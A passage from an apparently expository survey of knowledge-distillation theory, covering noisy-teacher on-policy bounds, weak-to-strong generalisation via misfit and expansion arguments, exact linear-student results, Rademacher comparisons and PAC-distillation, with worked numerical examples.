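On-policy training has a clearer theoretical advantage when the student is meant to outperform a noisy teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher that follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and a noise distribution otherwise. The goal is for the student to perform as well as the good policy would without the noise.

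The chance that a recorded text of $L$ tokens contains no noise is $(1-\eta)^L$, so clean examples of the later steps are rare. The number of texts that off-policy training needs can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(L+2)}$. For 1,000 tokens, this factor is about 24,000 at 1% noise and $2\times10^{22}$ at 5%. An on-policy student can write a cleaner prefix and then request a single token from the teacher, which is usually right. The general on-policy bound grows only as $L^2$, which is a million for 1,000 tokens. Leaving constants aside, the on-policy guarantee is better at 5% noise but not at 1%.

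The theorem assumes that the student's class contains the good policy and that the learner knows the noise distribution. Another version allows unknown noise if the good policy is deterministic and the noise is limited. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, Sriraman and colleagues found that their version of on-policy distillation clearly beat off-policy training when the teacher was noisy and did about as well when it was clean.

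### Comparisons from 2026

Two experiments from autumn 2026 found little difference in accuracy between training on student-generated and teacher-generated prefixes when each approach was properly tuned. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They varied the source of the prefixes and the direction of the KL divergence independently. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-generated prefixes and 73% with teacher-generated ones. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Student-generated prefixes did improve performance on harder versions of the arithmetic task, where they would be expected to matter more, but the advantage did not reliably last after further reinforcement learning.

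Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several specialist teachers from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, then distilled them back into the original model. The student could therefore represent each teacher exactly, which is the favourable case in the theory. In one mixture of tasks, training on the teachers' texts recovered 98.2% of the teachers' improvement, and on-policy distillation recovered 97.9%. In a mixture of three interactive tasks, the figures were 99.0% and 99.3%. On-policy distillation took 14.8 and 23.1 times as many GPU-hours, respectively. These ratios exclude the compute used to generate the teachers' texts, but they would still be about 10 and 7 if all of it were counted towards a single training run.

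Their off-policy data contained only successful texts. This filtering helped off-policy training much more than on-policy training, and the total variation bound does not directly cover it. They also repeated four published comparisons, tuning the learning rates separately and using successful teacher texts. The advantage of on-policy distillation fell from 5.5, 6.6, 34.3 and 6.0 points in the published results to 0.5, 2.8, 2.8 and 0.1 points in the new runs.

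Training on teacher texts and on-policy distillation gave different results when the teacher was larger than the student. Xie and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On the interactive target tasks, training on teacher texts recovered 99.3% of the available improvement, compared with 73.3% for on-policy distillation. But the student's scores on other tasks fell by 14.8 points with teacher texts and by 3.3 with on-policy distillation. So even when the student was much smaller than the teacher, errors on its own prefixes did not give on-policy distillation an advantage on the target tasks, although the student forgot less with that method.

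Engineers can also reduce exposure bias without student-written training text. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues found that mixing hard and soft labels made the student match the teacher less closely on teacher-written prefixes but more closely on student-written ones. Their explanation is that hard labels concentrate the student's probability on the teacher's choice, which helps when a token has to be exactly right, such as a plus sign in a calculation, while soft labels preserve variety where several words would do. Across seven teacher–student pairs, their methods for mixing the labels beat the on-policy methods they tested and cut training costs by a factor of 9.7.

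## When the student becomes more accurate than its teacher

A student can be more accurate than the teacher it copies, as in Morad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments. A bound that adds the teacher's error to other terms cannot prove such an improvement, because the total is always at least the teacher's error.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large pretrained language models on labels from much weaker models and found that the students consistently outperformed their teachers. They named this effect weak-to-strong generalisation.

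Proving that a student will improve on its teacher requires an argument about which of the teacher's mistakes the student cannot copy.

### Misfit and the projection argument

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, the student's squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. The misfit is the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training.

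Suppose that the input determines the true answer $y(x)$ and that $Q=P$. As before, $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is the average of $g(x)^2$ over new inputs. Let $f^*$ be the student in $F$ closest to the teacher, which training would find with unlimited data. The class $F$ must be convex and must contain the true function $y$. The teacher can be anything. Then

$$\lVert f^*-y\rVert^2\le\lVert t-y\rVert^2-\lVert f^*-t\rVert^2.$$

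To prove this, move a small fraction $s$ of the way from $f^*$ towards the truth. The new function is a weighted average of two members of $F$, so it is also in $F$ and cannot be closer to the teacher than $f^*$ is:

$$\lVert f^*+s(y-f^*)-t\rVert^2\ge\lVert f^*-t\rVert^2.$$

Multiplying out the left side, cancelling and dividing by $s$ gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f^*)(f^*-t)\big]+s\,\lVert y-f^*\rVert^2\ge0.$$

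As $s$ shrinks to zero, only the expectation remains, so it cannot be negative. Now write $y-t$ as $(y-f^*)+(f^*-t)$ and square it:

$$\lVert y-t\rVert^2=\lVert y-f^*\rVert^2+\lVert f^*-t\rVert^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f^*)(f^*-t)\big].$$

Dropping the last term gives the theorem. Geometrically, $f^*$ is the projection of the teacher onto $F$, and the lines from $f^*$ to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees.

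If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The triangle inequality alone, applied to the square roots of these quantities, would only place the student's error between 0.05 and 0.75.

A small example produces exactly these numbers. Each input has three independent features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true answer is $x_1$, and the teacher outputs $x_1+\sqrt{0.2}\,x_2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3$, so its error is $0.2+0.1=0.30$. The students are weighted sums of $x_1$ and $x_2$ only. The closest student to the teacher is $x_1+\sqrt{0.2}\,x_2$. It has the teacher's error from $x_2$ but not from $x_3$, so its misfit is 0.10 and its error is 0.20.

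If the students can also use $x_3$, the class is still convex and still contains the truth, so the theorem holds. But this richer class also contains the teacher, so the student closest to the teacher is now the teacher itself. The misfit falls to zero and the student's error rises to 0.30.

If the students can use only $x_2$, the class no longer contains the truth. The closest student is $\sqrt{0.2}\,x_2$, with a misfit of 1.10 and an error of 1.20. Subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error would give −0.80, but a squared error cannot be negative. A large misfit therefore indicates a large improvement over the teacher only if the class can represent the truth.

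Charikar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a pretrained model can come close to meeting these conditions. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a final linear layer on top of features learned in pretraining. Linear functions form a convex class, and a student with good features may be able to express the true function but not the mistakes caused by a teacher's poor features.

By this account, the "strong" model is the one with better features, even if it is smaller. In the synthetic experiments, an 8-layer student normally improved on a 2-layer teacher. But when pretraining used five tasks with 250 examples each, instead of ten with 2,000 each, the 2-layer network learned the better features. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the larger student lost.

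### Minimising misfit on a sample

In practice, training returns the student $\hat f$ with the smallest measured misfit on $n$ inputs. If all outputs are bounded, the squared loss is bounded and Lipschitz, so the Rademacher argument for a fixed teacher applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the misfit of $\hat f$ on new inputs exceeds that of $f^*$ by at most

$$\Delta=O\big(\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)\big)+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big).$$

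The projection inequality holds for any member of $F$ in place of $y$. Applying it to $\hat f$ gives

$$\lVert\hat f-f^*\rVert^2\le\lVert\hat f-t\rVert^2-\lVert f^*-t\rVert^2\le\Delta,$$

so the trained student is within $\sqrt\Delta$ of the ideal one. For many classes, $\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$ is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures the richness of the class. The square root of this falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, which explains the unusual rate in Charikar and colleagues' full theorem:

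$$\lVert\hat f-y\rVert^2\le\lVert t-y\rVert^2-\lVert\hat f-t\rVert^2+O(\sqrt\varepsilon)+O\Big(\big(\tfrac Cn\big)^{1/4}\Big)+O\Big(\big(\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}n\big)^{1/4}\Big).$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the best student in $F$ against the truth, so it is zero if $F$ contains the truth.

These extra terms can easily cancel the gain. In the example, $\Delta=0.01$ raises the bound on the student's error from 0.20 to $(\sqrt{0.20}+\sqrt{0.01})^2$, or about 0.30, the same as the teacher's error. If the best student instead has an error of $\varepsilon=0.01$, the proof adds at least 0.12 to the bound.

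A localised argument improves the dependence on $n$ because the loss is squared and the class is convex. For a linear student with $d$ features, the rate is $d/n$. With 10 features and 10,000 inputs, the bound in the example would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23, ignoring constants.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, carry out the Rademacher steps for classifiers. An f-divergence is any of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, including KL divergence, total variation and squared Hellinger distance. (The "f" in the name is not the student.) If $R$ is the average divergence from the truth and $\widehat M_n$ the measured divergence between student and teacher, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

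$$\big\lvert R(\hat f)-R(t)\big\rvert\le O\Big(\sqrt{\widehat M_n(\hat f)}\Big)+O\Big(\big(\tfrac Cn\big)^{1/4}\Big)+O\Big(\big(\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}n\big)^{1/4}\Big).$$

This result holds even if the class is not convex and does not contain the truth. However, the proof treats ratios of class probabilities as bounded, which in effect requires every probability to stay away from zero. Halving the sample terms requires 16 times as many inputs.

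The bound limits how far the student's error can fall below or rise above the teacher's, but it doesn't prove that the student will improve. If the measured misfit goes to zero as $n$ grows, the student's error converges to the teacher's. More teacher-labelled inputs can therefore remove an advantage that the student had on a smaller sample. Yao and colleagues take this as a reason to stop training early, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on a weak teacher's labels.

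Training on a small sample can even make the student more accurate than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear regression in which student and teacher have the same capacity and the student trains to convergence on $m$ teacher-labelled inputs. The student's weights then lie in a subspace of only $m$ dimensions, so the student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. In other simplified models, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that early stopping can filter out the teacher's noise, and Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's.

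### Cross-entropy

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the projection argument to all Bregman divergences, which obey a version of the projection inequality. For a convex function $\psi$, the Bregman divergence between $a$ and $b$ is the height of $\psi$ at $a$ above its tangent at $b$. Choosing $\psi(a)=a^2$ gives the squared difference $(a-b)^2$, and another choice gives KL divergence.

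For classification, suppose $F$ is convex and contains the Bayes probabilities $p^*$, and let $f^*$ be the student that minimises the average of $\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,t)$. Writing $\mathrm{CE}$ for cross-entropy, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(p^*,f^*)\le\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(p^*,t)-\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f^*\,\|\,t).$$

The student must therefore train on the reverse KL divergence, whereas ordinary distillation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,f)$. The guarantee is also limited to cross-entropy, which can fall without the classifier becoming more accurate.

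Convexity is a problem too, because the average of two logistic classifiers is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by making the student a weighted average of $k$ logistic classifiers on the same features. For $K$ classes, the inequality then holds with an extra error of order $\sqrt{K/k}$, provided that regularisation keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, this error with 100 classifiers is 0.14 for two classes and 3.2 for 1,000 classes.

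A single logistic classifier trained in the ordinary way satisfies a similar inequality, with the arguments of each KL divergence swapped, because its class is convex in the logits. If the class contains $p^*$, then the student's divergence $\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,p^*)$ is lower than the teacher's $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p^*)$ by at least $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,f)$, on average over inputs. But cross-entropy on true labels depends on $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,f)$, so this doesn't guarantee that the student's cross-entropy is lower than the teacher's.

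### Expansion

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) work directly with classification errors. Their argument uses similarities between inputs, so it does not need a convex class.

In their main example, the task is deciding whether a film review is positive. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. The student trains only on the labelled reviews. If the rule mislabels a share $\alpha$ of them, an earlier bound by Fu and colleagues (2020) limits the student's error on these reviews to at most $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.39 for $\alpha=0.11$. This bound exceeds $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha$ is below 3/4, so it cannot show that the student corrects any of the teacher's mistakes. It also counts every unlabelled review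 as an error, although guessing would get about half of them right.

Whether the student improves on its teacher depends on the student's features. A student that counts words can copy the teacher's rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". Copying is harder for a student that uses the overall meaning of a review, because it would have to label "an incredible waste of time" positive while labelling similar complaints negative.

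To see what the student needs to do, take the labelled reviews of one true class. Let $M$ be the share on which student and teacher disagree, and $u$ the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. The student is wrong on $M-\alpha u$ of the reviews where the teacher is right and on $\alpha(1-u)$ where both are wrong. Its error is therefore

$$R=M+\alpha-2\alpha u.$$

The triangle inequality gives $M+\alpha$, which ignores the corrections. The student beats the teacher exactly when more than half of their disagreements are corrections.

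Expansion guarantees a minimum for $u$. Two reviews are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. The class of reviews expands with constant $c$ if every set containing a share $v$ of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours that make up at least a share $cv$ of the wrongly labelled ones. This only has to hold for sufficiently large sets on which some student in $F$ is right.

Suppose the student gives the same answer to every paraphrase of a review. If it is right on a share $v$ of the correctly labelled reviews, it is also right on their neighbours, so $u\ge cv$. A student that learns the teacher's correct labels must therefore contradict some of the wrong ones.

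Overall, the student is right on $1-R=(1-\alpha)v+\alpha u$ of the reviews. Since $v\le u/c$, this gives $u\ge c'(1-R)$ with $c'=c/(1-\alpha+c\alpha)$. Substituting it into the formula for $R$ and solving gives

$$R\le\frac{M+\alpha-2\alpha c'}{1-2\alpha c'}.$$

With $\alpha=0.11$, $M=0.12$ and $c=0.85$, the bound is 0.05, less than half the teacher's error. The triangle inequality would give 0.23.

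Real students sometimes label paraphrases of the same review differently. If the student is inconsistent on a share $\rho$ of reviews, the bound rises by $2\alpha c'\rho/(1-2\alpha c')$. In the full theorem, a student can count as consistent on a review if it agrees on most neighbours instead of all of them, as long as the expansion doesn't depend on a few rare paraphrases.

Lang and colleagues also prove a bound for the reviews the teacher did not label. The training distribution $Q$ assigns these reviews zero probability, so a density-ratio bound would be infinite. The expansion bound can still be useful if the unlabelled reviews have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the incorrectly labelled reviews.

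### Which assumptions can be checked

The projection theorem requires strong assumptions about the student class but none about the teacher. An engineer can tell from the architecture whether the class is convex, and can estimate the misfit on fresh inputs without human labels. Checking whether the class contains the true function is harder, because it requires training the student on true labels and seeing whether any error remains.

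The expansion bound allows any student class and applies to whichever student results from training. But it depends on the choice of neighbours, and measuring $c$ requires true labels to identify the teacher's mistakes. Lang and colleagues prove that the value of $c$ measured on $n$ inputs is unlikely to exceed the true value by more than about $\sqrt{V/n}$, up to constants and logarithms, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the sets involved. However, $c$ is a minimum over all relevant sets, and finding the worst set is intractable, so they retrain the student on different samples and take the lowest value they find, which may be too high.

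Both approaches therefore need true labels to check their main assumption. An engineer who has those labels can measure the student's error on them and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound its true error, so the theorems are more useful for explaining why a student improves on its teacher than for certifying that it has.

### Tests on real models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 22 language classification datasets, using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and the performance GPT-4 reached when trained on true labels. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The same term reduced agreement with the teacher, which fits the idea that a student gains by not copying its teacher's mistakes. Results were poor for reward models, which predict the chatbot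 answers that people prefer. Burns and colleagues also caution that the students had already seen human-level work in pretraining, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to bring out.

Charikar and colleagues tested their theorem on predicting the properties of molecules, with a 12-layer student and eight 2-layer teachers of different widths. In synthetic tests, the student's gain over its teacher had almost exactly equalled the misfit, but here it was smaller. The student's squared error exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17 on the Lipop dataset and by 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL. For four of the ESOL teachers, the teacher's error minus the misfit was negative, which a squared error cannot be, so the extra terms in the theorem matter.

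Another suggestion is to choose the teacher for which this difference is smallest. This method picked the best student on the Lipop and ESOL datasets but not on FreeSolv, where the chosen student had an error of 5.00 and the best had 3.84. However, computing the teacher's error requires true labels, which an engineer could use to compare the students directly.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju used the smallest GPT-2 model to teach three larger ones on four language datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, the drop in loss from teacher to student. They attribute much of this gap to the students' inability to represent the truth, since even students trained on true labels had substantial test loss. When they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best student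 trained on those labels, the misfit matched the gain more closely.

Yao and colleagues compared losses on two datasets of chatbot answers, again with GPT-2 models. With the teacher's labels unaltered, reverse KL was more likely than most other divergences to beat cross-entropy, which gives some support to Mulgund and Pabbaraju's choice. When they inverted 10% to 40% of the labels, squared Hellinger distance was the most robust loss.

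Lang and colleagues tested the "incredible" and "horrible" rule on IMDb film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model, and GPT-4 helped write the paraphrases. The disagreement and student error in the table are the worst of five training runs.

| Labelled reviews | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Measured $c$ | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
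| Negative | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The bound correctly predicts that the student improves on the teacher for negative reviews. It does not predict an improvement for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the teacher. These values are estimates rather than guarantees, because they leave out the term for inconsistent answers and the measured $c$ may be too high. On reviews that the rule did not label, the student's error was 0.16 for negative reviews, against a bound of 0.37, and 0.29 for positive reviews, against a bound of 0.33.

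## Exact results for simple models, and limits on what any method can achieve

The bounds so far hold for every student in a class, and most hold for any teacher, so they must allow for the worst combination of the two. For a few simple models, researchers can instead work out which student results from training and how often it disagrees with its teacher. Phuong and Lampert (2019) did this in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* for a linear classifier trained on another linear classifier's outputs. They found that the student can copy the teacher perfectly from a finite transfer set.

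### Solving for the teacher's weights

The teacher has a weight vector $w_*$ with $d$ coordinates and gives each input $x$ the soft label $\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit into a probability. The student has the same form with weights $w$, and training minimises cross-entropy against the soft labels. The $n$ training inputs are independent draws from a distribution with a density, and $Q=P$. Training starts at $w=0$ and uses gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps until it converges. Under these assumptions, if $n\ge d$, the student learns exactly the teacher's weights with probability 1.

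The loss on each input is lowest when the student's probability equals the teacher's. The weights $w_*$ achieve this on every input at once, so any student that minimises the average loss must achieve it too. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal logits, and therefore

$$w\cdot x_i=w_*\cdot x_i\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

These are $n$ linear equations in $d$ unknown weights. Because the inputs have a density, any $d$ of them are linearly independent with probability 1, so $d$ equations have the unique solution $w=w_*$.

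A teacher with weights $(2,-1)$ assigns logits 1 and 0 to the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so its soft labels are 0.73 and 0.5. To match them, the student has to solve $w_1+w_2=1$ and $w_1+2w_2=0$, which gives the teacher's weights, $(2,-1)$. From hard labels, the student could learn only that both sums are at least zero, which is true for a wedge of weight vectors.

The theorem describes training that continues forever. If the teacher's logit is 10, changing the student's logit from 10 to 11 changes the student's probability by less than 0.0001, so the last part of convergence can be very slow. Phuong and Lampert extend the result to deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no non-linear step in between. The extension requires the starting weights to be small and to meet some technical conditions.

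### Fewer inputs than dimensions

With fewer than $d$ inputs, the equations have infinitely many solutions, and which one the student learns depends on the training method. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if the student's weights start at zero, they stay in the span of those inputs. The only solution in that span is the projection of $w_*$ onto it. In the example, a student trained only on $(1,1)$ learns the weights $(0.5,0.5)$.

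If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, as standard Gaussian inputs are, we can calculate how good this projection is. The squared cosine of the angle between student and teacher averages $n/d$, and the two classifiers disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle divided by 180°. For $d=100$:

| Inputs | Typical angle | Disagreement on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45° | 25% |
| 75 | 30° | 17% |
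| 90 | 18° | 10% |
| 100 | 0° | 0% |

Other input distributions can be much easier. Let $A(\theta)$ be the share of inputs that make an angle of at least $\theta$ with the line along $w_*$. For $n<d$ and any angle $\beta$ between 0° and 90°, Phuong and Lampert prove that the expected disagreement is at most

$$A(\beta)+A(90^\circ-\beta)^n.$$

The proof uses the fact that projecting onto a larger space can only bring the student closer to the teacher. The student's angle to the teacher is therefore no larger than that of the training input closest to the teacher's line. Suppose a new input lies within $\beta$ of that line, and at least one training input lies within $90^\circ-\beta$ of it. The student is then less than 90° from the new input, measured on the correct side, so it gives the teacher's answer. A disagreement requires either a new input more than $\beta$ from the line, which accounts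 for the first term, or $n$ training inputs that are all more than $90^\circ-\beta$ from it, which accounts for the second.

If every input lies within 60° of the teacher's line and a tenth of them lie within 30°, setting $\beta=60^\circ$ makes the first term zero and the second $0.9^n$. With 50 inputs, the expected disagreement is therefore at most about 0.5%, even in 1,000 dimensions.

For evenly spread inputs in many dimensions, however, the bound is useless. Almost every input is nearly perpendicular to $w_*$, and either $\beta$ or $90^\circ-\beta$ is at most 45°, so one of the two terms is very close to 1. At $n=90$ in the table, the bound is still about 1, while the true disagreement is 10%.

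Two experiments in the 2019 paper test what the theorem depends on. In the first, students with 1,000 dimensions were trained on only 20 inputs, and they disagreed with the teacher less as the inputs became better aligned with it. The second used 784-pixel MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with a transfer set of 100 images. Phuong and Lampert took the student found by gradient descent and added random vectors perpendicular to every input in the transfer set. This doesn't change the outputs on that set, so every resulting student has a measured mismatch of zero. Students with larger added vectors generally disagreed more with the teacher on test images.

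Phuong and Lampert also prove that adding training data never increases the angle between the student and the teacher. They conclude that more data can never make the student worse. This holds for evenly spread inputs, where a smaller angle means less disagreement, but when the inputs favour certain directions, the student can disagree with the teacher more often even as the angle shrinks.

### The general bound at n = d = 100

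The Rademacher bound gives a very different picture of the same problem. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, calculate the complexity of linear functions $w\cdot x/\sqrt d$ whose weight vector has length $\Gamma\sqrt d$, on inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. In high dimensions it is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)=\frac{\Gamma}{\sqrt{n/d}}.$$

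At $n=d=100$ the complexity is $\Gamma$, which is also the typical size of the functions' outputs. With $\Gamma=1$, the truncated loss and $\delta=0.01$, the fixed-teacher theorem bounds the gap by $2+0.15=2.15$, although the loss never exceeds 1. The bound drops below 1 only at about 463 inputs and reaches 0.1 at about 46,300, whereas the teacher-matching risk is zero from 100 inputs onwards by the exact theorem. The localised rate of $d/n$ is also uninformative at $n=d$, where it equals 1.

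Both results are correct. With no limit on its weights, a linear student with 100 dimensions can reproduce any 100 numbers. If the teacher's outputs were random noise, the student would still have a measured mismatch of zero but would be useless on new inputs. The general bound has to cover that teacher, whereas the exact theorem excludes it by assuming the teacher is linear.

Abbara and colleagues make the same comparison for classifiers that output only $+1$ or $-1$. On Gaussian inputs in high dimension $d$, linear classifiers can fit almost any random labelling of up to $2d$ inputs. The Rademacher complexity therefore stays at 1 until $n=2d$ and then falls roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$. A typical student, drawn at random from all the weight vectors that reproduce a linear teacher's training labels, has far lower error than the bound at every sample size they plot.

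They also give an informal explanation of why the bound is so pessimistic. If the labels are coin tosses, every classifier is wrong on half of new inputs, so its generalisation gap is one half minus its training error. For the classifier that fits the coin tosses best, that gap is exactly half the Rademacher complexity. The bound therefore allows for a gap at least as large as the one that classifier would have if the labels were random and there were nothing to learn.

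For a network with one hidden layer of $K$ units that vote on the answer, the complexity is expected to stay at 1 until $n/d$ reaches the order of $K\sqrt{\ln K}$. The typical error already falls in proportion to $Kd/n$ once $n/d$ is well above $K$. In principle, this leaves a range of sample sizes where students generalise well but the bound guarantees nothing. The range is narrow because $\sqrt{\ln K}$ is only about 2.6 even for 1,000 units. Some of these values come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

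Typical-case results depend heavily on the match between student and teacher. Suppose the teacher's logit also uses some features that the student lacks, and that all the features are independent Gaussians. To the student, the missing part looks like random noise. If this part has variance $s^2$ and we fit the student's $d$ weights to the teacher's logits by least squares, a classical formula gives the expected excess squared error for $n>d+1$:

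$$s^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

With $d=100$, this is infinite at 101 inputs, about $11s^2$ at 110, about $s^2$ at 200 and $0.1s^2$ at 1,100. So a slightly mismatched student is close to its worst at the sample size where a perfectly matched student becomes exact, and near that point more data can increase its error. This peak is an instance of double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again. *Theoretical Characterization of Generalization in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) finds that the student's excess risk can be non-monotonic in this way in both the teacher's and the student's ratio of dimensions to examples.

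### Wide neural networks

In a very wide neural network, each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the weight changes. The features of this linear model are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. Guangda Ji and Zhanxing Zhu used this approximation in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* to extend the linear theory to two-class neural networks.

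The number of weights now replaces $d$ and is far larger than $n$, so the student never reaches the point of exact recovery. Training projects an ideal weight change, the one that would fit the targets everywhere, onto the space spanned by the training inputs' features. Let $\alpha_n$ be the angle between the trained and the ideal weight change, both measured from the weights that would make the network output zero. Student and teacher can disagree on an input only if its features make an angle of more than $90^\circ-\alpha_n$ with the ideal weight change. The disagreement is therefore at most $A(90^\circ-\alpha_n)$, where $A$ now refers to features instead of raw inputs.

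Phuong and Lampert's earlier bound used the angle of the best single training input instead of $\alpha_n$. Ji and Zhu show that this makes the bound equal to 1 for networks with the common ReLU activation, because every input's features are nearly perpendicular to the ideal direction. Using $\alpha_n$ fixes this when $n$ is large enough, but Ji and Zhu's bound is also loose on small samples, as they acknowledge. For the evenly spread inputs in the table above, it is still above 0.99 at $n=90$. Calculating it also requires the ideal weight change, which they approximate by training on a practically unlimited stream of examples. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a student's accuracy than for predicting it before training.

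In their experiments, disagreement with a perfect teacher fell as a power of $n$, fastest when the student trained only on soft labels. They also observed a power law for residual networks on CIFAR. They attribute the slower fall with hard labels to a jump that these labels add to the logits the student has to learn, at the boundary between the classes. The weights then keep growing with more examples instead of settling, and the angle $\alpha_n$ shrinks more slowly. When the teacher makes mistakes, they find that a small share of hard labels helps, because it can correct individual outputs and turn the student's weights towards the ideal direction.

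### PAC-distillation

The theorems above concern particular training methods. In 2024, Boix-Adserà asked how many inputs the best possible method would need. The definition adapts PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), a standard framework in which an algorithm sees random inputs with their labels and must find a good classifier. In PAC-distillation, the algorithm also receives the teacher itself, including its weights. It must return a student from a given class $F$ that satisfies

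$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)\ne t(x)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every teacher in a given class and every input distribution. Only the distribution is unknown. If the student class contains the teacher, the algorithm can return the teacher without seeing any inputs. A linear student could therefore copy a linear teacher's weights directly, where Phuong and Lampert's student needs $d$ inputs to work them out.

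Perfect distillation is possible if some algorithm can reach every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ given enough inputs. Boix-Adserà proves that when it is possible, and the possible inputs can be listed as a sequence, $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ inputs are enough. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$ this is 461 inputs, whatever the size of the two classes.

The proof numbers all the possible inputs. Because perfect distillation is possible, for every $m$ the class $F$ contains a student that agrees with the teacher on the first $m$ inputs. The algorithm draws $n$ inputs, notes the highest number among them, and returns a student that agrees with the teacher up to that number. This student can disagree with the teacher only on higher-numbered inputs. If those had a total probability above $\varepsilon$, all $n$ draws would have missed them, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le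 e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon n}=\delta$ gives the result.

The earlier bound for a student that reproduces every training text was $\ln(|F|/\delta)/n$, so the required number of texts grew with $\ln|F|$. The new result has no $\ln|F|$ term because this algorithm can check a student against the teacher on inputs outside its sample. However, the theorem covers only the number of inputs needed, and finding the right student might take an impractical amount of computation.

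Access to the teacher can also reduce computation. Suppose a network's answer depends on only $k$ of its $d$ binary inputs. Computer scientists conjecture that learning such a rule from noisy examples takes on the order of $d^k$ operations, or ten billion for $d=100$ and $k=5$. If a trained network already computes the rule, an algorithm can extract it by evaluating the network on a few hundred inputs of its own choosing, ignoring constant factors. Boix-Adserà also gives a method that extracts a decision tree from a network in polynomial time, if the inputs are uniformly distributed and the tree's intermediate steps are linear functions of the network's internal activity.

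### When no student can match the teacher

If no student in $F$ can match the teacher, the goal is an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$. This can take far more inputs, even when the algorithm has full access to the teacher.

Boix-Adserà's example uses a teacher that always outputs 0. The inputs come in $m$ pairs, and each student outputs 1 on one member of every pair and 0 on the other, so every student is wrong on half of the possible inputs. The best student makes its mistakes on the rarer member of each pair. To find this student, the algorithm must learn which member is rarer in nearly every pair, and the teacher contains no information about that. The task is like finding which way each of $m$ slightly biased coins is biased, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses per coin.

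The number of inputs is therefore of order $m/\varepsilon^2$, which is ten million for $m=1{,}000$ pairs and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The constant in the proof is 1/20,000, so the guaranteed minimum in this case is 500 inputs. For some infinite classes, no finite number of inputs is enough.

For ordinary learning, the VC dimension determines the required number of examples up to constants. Distillation into an imperfect class has no such measure. One candidate was the VC dimension of the students left after removing every student whose mistakes include all of another student's. This gives an upper bound, but Boix-Adserà constructs a case where the measure is infinite and the algorithm needs no inputs. Fan Chen and Alexander Rakhlin then pointed out that the problem is equivalent to an older, more general learning problem, for which mathematicians had already proved that no measure similar to the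 VC dimension exists.

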